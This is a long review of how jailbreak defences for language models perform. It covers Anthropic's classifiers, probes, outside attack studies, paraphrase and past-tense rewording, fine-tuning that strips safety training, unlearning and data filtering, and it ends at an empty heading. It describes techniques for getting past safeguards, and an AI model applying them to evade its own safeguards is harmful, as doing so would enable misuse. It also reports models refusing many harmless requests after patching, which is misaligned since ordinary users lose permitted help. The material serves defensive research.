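Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four contestants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because it involved giving the model parts of an answer. The most successful approaches included codes, role play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words and prompt injection.

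Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reports that each of the four took at least 33 hours of effort, and 50 hours on average. Contestants who had solved seven questions still needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so a working technique did not immediately work on new questions. The answers were also usually less detailed than an unguarded model's. On one question, successful jailbreaks scored 6.0 points on average, compared with 9.6 for the unguarded model. Some of that gap probably arose because contestants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark.

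The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Contestants got immediate marks for their answers, whereas someone building a weapon would have to test the instructions to see if they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated suspicious accounts and patched the flaws attackers found.

In May 2025, Anthropic deployed classifiers that were smaller than those in the contest and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warns in its report that these changes might make them less robust.

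### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor and the original's flaws. In further testing of the original, attackers found four techniques that got the model to answer all the target questions, after an average of 27 hours each.

The design's main weakness was judging the prompt and the answer separately. Some attackers scattered a request through harmless-looking material and had the model put it back together. Others had the model answer in metaphors or code words that looked innocent without the question. These attacks tend to make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could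 find others that reduce the model's performance less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. To compare systems, they counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning techniques that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Per query, attackers found these less than half as often as in the original design. It took 100 hours to find one that got answers to all eight questions. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the original pair, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

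Anthropic cut the cost with a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one for a decision. If the two cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the small one escalates a share f of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

In the first version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of exchanges to it. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm sends the exchange to the large classifier instead of causing a refusal.

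A cascade saves money but gives up some protection. An attacker has to fool only the small classifier, because the large one checks only what the small one flags. Anthropic therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks in its own test data. In the bounty programme, attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and none got the model to answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

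### The probe as a first stage

In the final system, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. It multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w and b are learned numbers, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Claude already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

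It is hard to train a probe to judge unfinished answers because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Harmful exchanges often start harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give those openings high harm scores too. Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm, and in training gives the most weight to the passages with the highest harm scores.

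On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than either alone. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than another text classifier's scores did. But Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation on old attacks, and an attacker who knew about the two layers might find prompts that get past both.

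The final system escalates about 5.5% of traffic and decides those cases using a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's score (45%). Anthropic tested it on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of them. In about 1,736 hours of testing, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. They found no technique that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

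| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the final system were no better than the cascade, attackers would average about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries and would find one or none almost half the time. If it were no better than the original design, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original. This combined comparison is better evidence that reading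 both sides of the exchange helps, although Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds.

The system's improvements in cost and refusal rate depend on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues say it costs a fortieth as much as the expensive exchange classifier, but it costs about a twenty-ninth as much as the original design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says refusals fell by 87%, which compares the system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38-point increase in refusals in the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the original design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so on that comparison refusals fell by about a third. The cost reduction is large on either comparison, and Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

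### A single forbidden topic

A classifier can be weak even if it covers only one narrow subject. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop models from helping people make a bomb. They counted an attack as successful only if a human judge found usable detail well beyond what Wikipedia offers. They tested seven models with ordinary safety training, three versions of a model retrained to refuse jailbreaks, and five classifiers. Each failed against at least one type of attack.

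The researchers then built their own classifier by giving GPT-4o a checklist and both sides of the conversation. Ordinary code blocked the answer if GPT-4o ticked any item or departed from the expected format. People attacked the system more than 3,000 times, and the researchers used the six successful attacks to improve it. The researchers then tried 321 existing jailbreaks, one of which broke the classifier consistently.

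Their results table gives this classifier a score of 100%, the worst possible, for that test. The score is the share of harmless requests that a classifier would have to refuse to stop every jailbreak found. This classifier caught 320 jailbreaks and missed one, but it had no adjustable threshold, so the only way to stop the last one was to block every request.

Three of the researchers, Mrinank Sharma, Jesse Mu and Ethan Perez, were also on the team that published Constitutional Classifiers shortly afterwards. That team trained its classifiers instead of giving written instructions to an existing model. The trained classifiers took less compute to run, and the team could correct their weaknesses systematically. But the team also changed the definition of failure. In the bomb study, a defence failed if it let through one sufficiently detailed answer. The Constitutional Classifiers prototype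 would have failed by that standard too, because attackers got at least half-detailed answers to all ten of its questions. They got such answers to the hardest question in four reports and to the easiest in more than thirty.

### Scope, money and the definition of success

The definition changed because Anthropic is trying to stop people without expertise from building these weapons, and it assumes they would need dozens of detailed answers over weeks or months. It therefore does not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only some questions, or requests for single, widely available facts. Most published defences face a stricter test, such as the one in the twelve-defence study, where a single success counted as a break.

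Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show how needing many answers hinders an attacker. They assume that a project takes N steps and that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, roughly the success rate of their best participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step is 0.6ᴺ, which is 0.6% for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because a technique that works on one will probably work on the others. This is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. The company acknowledges that its safeguards offer less protection when an attacker needs only a little help.

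A narrow scope still helps when a company spends enough on it. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described tests by his team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). On one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. A narrow scope also means that fewer requests from ordinary users are wrongly refused. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon instead of chemical weapons alone, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of production traffic.

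Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved with larger classifiers, more training examples and more variety in those examples. All three cost money, as does hiring attackers to test the result. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke one in ten minutes but needed more than seven hours to break the other. He attributes such gains to targeted investment by the companies. In a public contest that his team helped run, models' general ability, as measured by a science test, explained only about a tenth of the differences in their robustness.

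### Tests from outside

Anthropic designed and graded most of these tests, although the attackers were mostly outsiders. UK AISI has since broken the classifiers independently. Its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a fully automated attack produced a universal jailbreak without inside access to the classifier. On biological misuse questions that the attack had not used during its search, the average score for technical detail rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic extra prompting. The search took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. A similar search also beat the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.

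In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) say the version they attacked, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 27 November 2025. Four days later, Anthropic began its trial of the final system with the probe, so the researchers probably broke an earlier version. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

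The $330 excludes most of what the attack required. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. The attack also triggered the classifiers a great many times. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, but an ordinary customer would probably have lost access long before the search finished. UK AISI concludes that companies should watch for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a better filter on single exchanges may not be enough. Both companies have added measures against this particular attack.

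McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *STACK*, an earlier outside study. They built a system of layered filters from open models, which anyone could inspect. Standard attacks never succeeded against it, but an attack designed to defeat the layers one after another succeeded 71% of the time.

By late 2026, outside groups were regularly comparing safeguards across companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates aren't directly comparable to Anthropic's one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, because Gray Swan counts each successful attempt, while Anthropic counts only techniques that get answers to most of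 a list of questions.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses a measure closer to Anthropic's. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and estimated the cost of finding a combination that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It found none for Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards include Anthropic's newer classifiers, or for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58.

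FAR.AI's $14,000 isn't comparable to UK AISI's $330, because FAR.AI priced a search by a low-skilled attacker who recombines familiar tricks, rather than a new method that took months to invent. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and on some models skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as its automated search. The price of breaking Grok matters more than Claude's classifiers for someone who wants forbidden information and doesn't care which model provides it.

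## Does a patch for one jailbreak also stop the reworded version?

A developer that learns of a jailbreak usually has only one or a few working prompts. It can easily block those exact prompts, but attackers can reword them. How much the patch achieves depends on paraphrase transfer. An attack transfers if it still works after rewording, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and a patch transfers if training on one example also stops related attacks.

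A patch for one jailbreak usually blocks new harmful requests that use the same trick. It is less reliable against variants of the trick, and least reliable against an attacker who searches the patched system for jailbreaks that still work.

### Why refusals lag behind abilities

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces much of the problem to what it calls mismatched generalisation. A language model first learns many ways of reading and writing from a huge, varied body of text, a stage known as pretraining. Safety training comes later and uses fewer, less varied examples. The model can therefore understand requests in forms that its safety training never covered, and it may answer them as it would any other request. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read a standard text encoding but had probably never seen an example of refusing a request written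 in it.

To test the idea, the researchers took 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They attacked the models using mismatched generalisation and a second weakness, the conflict between training to follow instructions and training to refuse. The attacks succeeded on all 32 prompts. The companies had used such prompts to guide their safety training, but the models' refusals did not carry over to new forms of the same requests.

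Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This is hard for a filter to achieve because it is usually smaller than the main model. If the main model can read a form of text that the filter can't, an attacker can write requests in that form, as with the disguised requests that got past WildGuard.

Filters can also misjudge ordinary rewording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase a set of answers and ran all the versions through six open guard models. Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe flipped the other way. Changes in meaning probably explain some of the flips, since a small model checked the paraphrases and some published paraphrases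 are noticeably milder than the originals.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every paraphrase of an answer a similar score, which cut the average flip rate by 45% to 81%. The benefit was less consistent in styles left out of the training, such as legalese and mock Shakespeare. In those styles, the larger Llama Guard 3's flip rate fell from 58% to 37% on confidently unsafe answers but rose from 6% to 10% on confidently safe ones. The study did not test deliberate attempts to fool the guards.

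### From one example to its relatives

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a patch blocks other versions of an attack when the developer has seen only one example. They used six kinds of jailbreak, including encodings, automated rewriting and conversations that gradually move towards a forbidden subject. For each kind, a language model made about 1,000 attempts to adapt the example to other harmful requests, a step called proliferation. They built five types of patch from these imitations and a set of harmless requests, then tested the patches on GPT-4o and two smaller open models.

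The best patch was a retrained input filter, Llama Guard 2. It cut the success rate of the same attacks by a factor of more than 240 when they carried new harmful requests. It cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15 for variants of each attack that the researchers had kept out of the training, such as one with a different encoding.

If an attack and its variant both worked half the time before the patch, the original would work about once in 480 attempts afterwards, and the variant about once in 30. The filter generalised beyond its examples, but it was much weaker against modified attacks. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the filter could succeed more often.

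Across the known attacks and the variants combined, the average success rate was 12% when the filter was retrained without the imitations and about 1.3% when it was retrained with the full set. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but this test somewhat favored it because the harmless requests came from the same collection as those used in training.

Anthropic uses rapid response in its safeguards. However, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that tainting 1% of the training data could make the retrained filter block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks designed to exploit the flaw.

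A more recent patch transferred almost perfectly to unseen variants and still failed against a determined search. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, studied attacks that leave a harmful request unchanged but add material that leads the guard to judge a harmless passage instead. Kanwat retrained Shieldstral, a small guard model from Mistral, to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part:

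target(c) = max(f₀(c), f₀(s₁), …, f₀(sₙ))

Here c is the whole text, s₁ to sₙ are its parts, and f₀ is the score the original guard gives to a piece of text on its own. A harmless passage can't lower this target, however the attacker presents it.

| Attack on Shieldstral | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attack families used in training | 69.4% | 0.7–1.4% |
| Attack families left out of training | 75.0% | 0.8–1.6% |
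| Every preset form of the attack, tried in turn | 50 of 50 requests | 4 of 50 |
| Search guided by the guard's score | 50 of 50 requests | 47 of 50 |

These figures include only the harmful requests that the guard flags when nobody is attacking it, which are about half of all the harmful requests. The first two rows use harmless passages that were not in the training data.

The guided search succeeded 47 times, although the patch looks close to a fix in the first three rows. The search could query the guard up to 300 times per request and see its score each time. In 34 of the 47 successes, it put the added material in a position that fewer than 2% of the training attacks had used. The left-out families differed from the training families in other ways, such as the language of their labels, but all the attacks sampled from them used the position that was usual in training. A test on left-out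 attacks therefore covers only the kinds of difference the tester thought to include.

Adding ordinary harmless text without the attack's defining structure also worked for 26 of the 47 requests. The guard had a more general weakness that the patch had only partly reduced.

Kanwat also tried training the guard to match the score of the original text and ignore any text added after it. This version missed only 2.1% of attacks from the left-out families. But when the original text was harmless and the addition was harmful, it flagged only 0.8% of cases, compared with 100% for the main version. The change stopped harmless additions from misleading the guard, but it let attackers hide harmful text in the addition.

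### Famous prompts and new ones

Guards can also do much worse on new prompts even when nobody adapts an attack to them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

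One possible explanation is that the guards were trained on the public prompts or close copies of them (contamination). This is plausible because some of the jailbreaks had been circulating since 2022 and 2023, but Young says the study can't prove it.

Many of the public prompts are open requests for something harmful, while most of Young's place the request in a business or research setting, so a guard that has memorised nothing could still do worse on Young's. Some of Young's prompts are so mild that letting them through may be right. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles of attack expected to succeed, and that their small number leaves a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

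The mix of harmful and harmless prompts also affects the accuracy figures. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless conversations, which most guards handled well, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones, so the mix doesn't fully explain its fall in accuracy. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so the mix explains more or less all of its fall.

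Young's study is therefore good evidence that a high score on public prompts may not carry over to new styles of attack, at least for some guards. It is weaker evidence about rewording, because the new prompts are not reworded versions of the old ones. Rewording the public prompts while keeping their style and intent would be a better test of contamination.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested three well-known jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a fixed persona. The prompts succeeded on 95% to 100% of harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model, but on no more than 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han think this is because developers have trained newer models against fixed personas.

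That training did not protect the models from other kinds of attack. The strongest attack that disguised the request as a different kind of task succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The disguised attacks had 36 tries per request and the personas only five, but the extra tries explain little of the difference, because plain harmful requests sent 36 times succeeded only 8% of the time on GPT-4o and 6% on Claude.

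### The past tense

Training that changes a model's weights can also fail to stop reworded requests, even when the rewording is simple. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, 57% of the past-tense versions on the first attempt, and 88% when allowed 20 different rewordings of each. With the same 20 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53% and Llama 3 8B from 0% to 27%.

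These rates depend on which model judges the answers. GPT-4 was the judge for the figures above, while a judge based on Llama 3 counted 65% of the past-tense attacks on GPT-4o as successful. By the second judge's ratings, GPT-4o resisted GCG, an older string-based attack, much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but was more vulnerable to the simple past-tense rewording. GCG's success rate fell from 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1% on the newer GPT-4o, while the past-tense attack's rose from 47% to 65%.

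Questions about the future worked less well, succeeding on 61% of requests to GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two possible reasons. Safety training may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Reasoning summaries from OpenAI's o1 models give some support to the second idea. In several successful attacks, the summary included a note that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was historical.

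The same rewording got most requests past a wrapper. OpenAI's input filters in front of the o1 models blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The researchers had no access to the filters and had not designed the rewordings to evade them.

To see if more training would help, the researchers retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed these with different amounts of ordinary conversation, then tested the model on 50 other harmful requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

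| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The patch worked well on new past-tense requests. But the versions that nearly eliminated the attack also refused at least a fifth of the harmless requests, so much of the failure shifted to ordinary users. The version with 2% refusals in its training data was a better compromise, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off. The test used the same kind of rewording as the training, so it does not show whether the patch works against other kinds.

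*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026), a follow-up, found the weakness in image generators. Its attack starts with a past-tense rewording and strengthens the historical framing whenever the model refuses. This adaptive attack succeeded 83% of the time on Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% on Stable Diffusion XL, an open model with weaker filters. The exact rates are uncertain, because another set of results in the paper gives averages of 62% for the adaptive attack and 34% for a single past-tense rewording. Results on image generators don't settle whether current text models have the same weakness.

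### Blocking the form instead of the harm

If a patch's filter learns to recognize an attack by its surface features rather than by what makes it harmful, it will also block harmless text that shares those features and miss harmful text that lacks them.

Lists of text patterns also miss new attacks and flag harmless text. Kanwat tested a list that stopped every attack in the training families but missed 23% of those in the left-out families. Nearly all the misses came from two families with non-English labels. With the list added, the guard flagged 59% of harmless forms, FAQs and similar documents, up from 6%. Peng and colleagues tested automatically written patterns that cut the success of known attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but these lost much more of their effect on variants than the retrained filter did.

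Retraining reduces this problem but does not always remove it. Kanwat's method hardly changed how often Shieldstral flagged harmless text. On Llama Guard 3, however, the share of harmless texts flagged for containing the attack's structure and a harmless addition rose from 2.4% to 22.5%. Kanwat does not know why the two guards differed.

The main models may sometimes learn the form of an attack too. In Luo and Han's tests, the famous jailbreak personas succeeded less often on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 than the same harmful requests with no jailbreak, which succeeded 7% and 5% of the time with the same number of tries.

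Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found something similar in current open models. They ran eleven known types of jailbreak against eight models. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for plain harmful requests to 18.7% under attack, so known techniques still work. The average rise was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

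The three larger models may have learned to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Maple and colleagues also consider other explanations, including real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts and errors by the automated judges. Sending the models harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak would help separate these explanations, because a model that had learned to recognize only the form would refuse those too.

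## Does changing the weights remove the failure?

Changing the weights usually doesn't remove the failure if the model has already learned the ability behind it. Refusal training, adversarial training, circuit breakers and current unlearning methods mostly change when a model uses what it knows, and a small amount of further training can bring the ability back. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more thorough because the model never learns it, but the model can still use that material when someone supplies it. Weight updates can also move a failure to situations that the developer did not train or test for.

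### Refusal training

Refusal training shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for giving answers that human raters prefer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured which parts of an answer this training changes. They compared the safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the base versions from before that training. They fed both versions harmful answers to 330 requests and, at each position k in the answer, compared the probabilities the two versions gave to the next token:

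Dₖ = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the safety-trained model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Dₖ is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

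Refusals tend to open with a stock phrase. The safety-trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of the tests. When the researchers made the base models, which had no safety training, start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. When the researchers gave the safety-trained models the opening of a harmful answer, those models went from almost never giving harmful answers to giving them more than half the time.

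Qi and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example refusals don't normally begin with half a harmful answer. A model that consistently opens with a refusal during training also gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

The shortcut is easy to undo. The researchers trained the safety-trained Llama further, a process called fine-tuning, on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four adjustments of the weights and to 87.9% after six. Six adjustments are too few to teach a model much about a subject, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers carried out the same kind of attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune, so the risk extends beyond models with public weights.

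*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports an argument that safety fine-tuning is itself often a "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. Unlike a filter, this wrapper is part of the weights and is copied with them, but anyone who can train the weights can remove it.

Developers can train models to refuse even partway through an answer. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more robust to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged training that suppressed unsafe text throughout the answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method, and the models better resisted attacks that supply a harmful opening. Such training makes a harmful answer less likely wherever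 the attacker starts, but it doesn't remove the knowledge the model would use to write one.

Models' activations also seem to reflect harm long after the models have stopped refusing. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers interrupted harmful answers by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The activations at that marker clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation grew clearer as the answers got longer. A probe can therefore use this signal even when the model doesn't refuse.

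### Adversarial training and circuit breakers

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training, usually with prompts, and teaches it to resist the attacks that work. In latent adversarial training, the developer instead disturbs the model's activations in whatever direction brings out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. The developer hopes to find abilities that no training prompt would have revealed.

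Circuit breakers also work on activations. The developer adds small sets of trainable weights at several layers and trains them with two goals. On harmless text, the activations should stay as they were. On harmful text, the new activations should be at right angles to the old ones:

h_new · h_old = 0

Circuit breakers are meant to scramble the model's processing of harmful material, so that it can't produce a useful answer even if it doesn't refuse. In the twelve-defence study, adaptive prompts still beat them every time.

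O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training, to suppress models' knowledge of biology related to weapons. Both versions worked well at first, but the protection quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopedia text. That text could hardly have taught the models the missing biology, so the safeguards must have hidden the knowledge without removing it. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could undo the protection by accident.

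### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to delete particular knowledge from a finished model. One of the simplest methods, gradient difference, trains the model on two sets of text with opposite aims:

loss = −(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

Training lowers the total, so the model gets worse at predicting the text it should forget while staying good at the rest. α sets the balance between forgetting and retention. Another method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's activations on dangerous text and preserves them on other text.

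An unlearned model answers questions on the forgotten subject badly, but that could mean either that the knowledge has gone or that the model no longer brings it out. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference using facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the resulting weights give no clue to the answer:

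I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger tested it by retraining. They split a set of facts into five groups of 157, applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, so the retraining could not teach the model the answers in the fifth group. Any it got right had to come from knowledge already in its weights.

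recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods the researchers tried. The facts included the dates of historical events and the answers to exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. On the historical dates, they increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep had dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

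Unlearning worked better on invented birthdays that the researchers had just taught the model. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. That may be close to real removal, because a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% on the same multiple-choice test. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short extra round of training leaves only a superficial trace that is easy to reverse. Tests that teach a model something new and then make it forget may therefore overstate how well unlearning works.

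The retraining test can show that a model has hidden knowledge but can't prove that the knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also needs separate, unguessable facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

Newer unlearning methods try to make the change last. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing methods mostly alter the dominant patterns in a model's activations, and relearning easily reverses those changes. The paper's proposed method also alters minor patterns, and these changes largely survived relearning.

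Unlearning can also cause new failures. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, warns that changing the weights can badly damage a model's general ability. Methods that work while the model is running, such as corrupting the input or editing activations, avoid this but may leave the knowledge in place. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes attacks that reconstruct the deleted data by comparing the model before and after unlearning, which attackers can do if the developer has published both versions. The comparison can also help reveal whether other people's data, which nobody asked to delete, was in the training set.

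### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data before a model learns from it. This requires pretraining a new model, so it isn't a quick repair for an existing one. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. They wanted the models to lack certain biology knowledge, a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

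The filter began with a list of keywords drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. A strict version removed every document containing at least two of the keywords, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which could restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a test in which they rated each possible answer separately, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, which undid the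 circuit breakers, had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores because they had little hidden knowledge to uncover.

The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so anyone who can fine-tune a large model could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this but expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The set of documents and questions they used cost its creators more than $200,000 to assemble, and the documents are fairly harmless. Someone who wanted to teach a model to help with weapons would need more dangerous material and the expertise to select it.

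A clear weakness of the filtered models is that they can still use information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. Filtered models did well with the summary, but models with circuit breakers often failed even when they had it, so the two methods complement each other. No combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

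This matters most for agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if dangerous information is that easy to find, a person could also find it without the model. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the weakness could be useful. The company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and let the model read it only when working for trusted users. Access would then depend on a wrapper, but a jailbreak that didn't reach the database would extract little sensitive material from the weights.

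### Finer filters and active suppression

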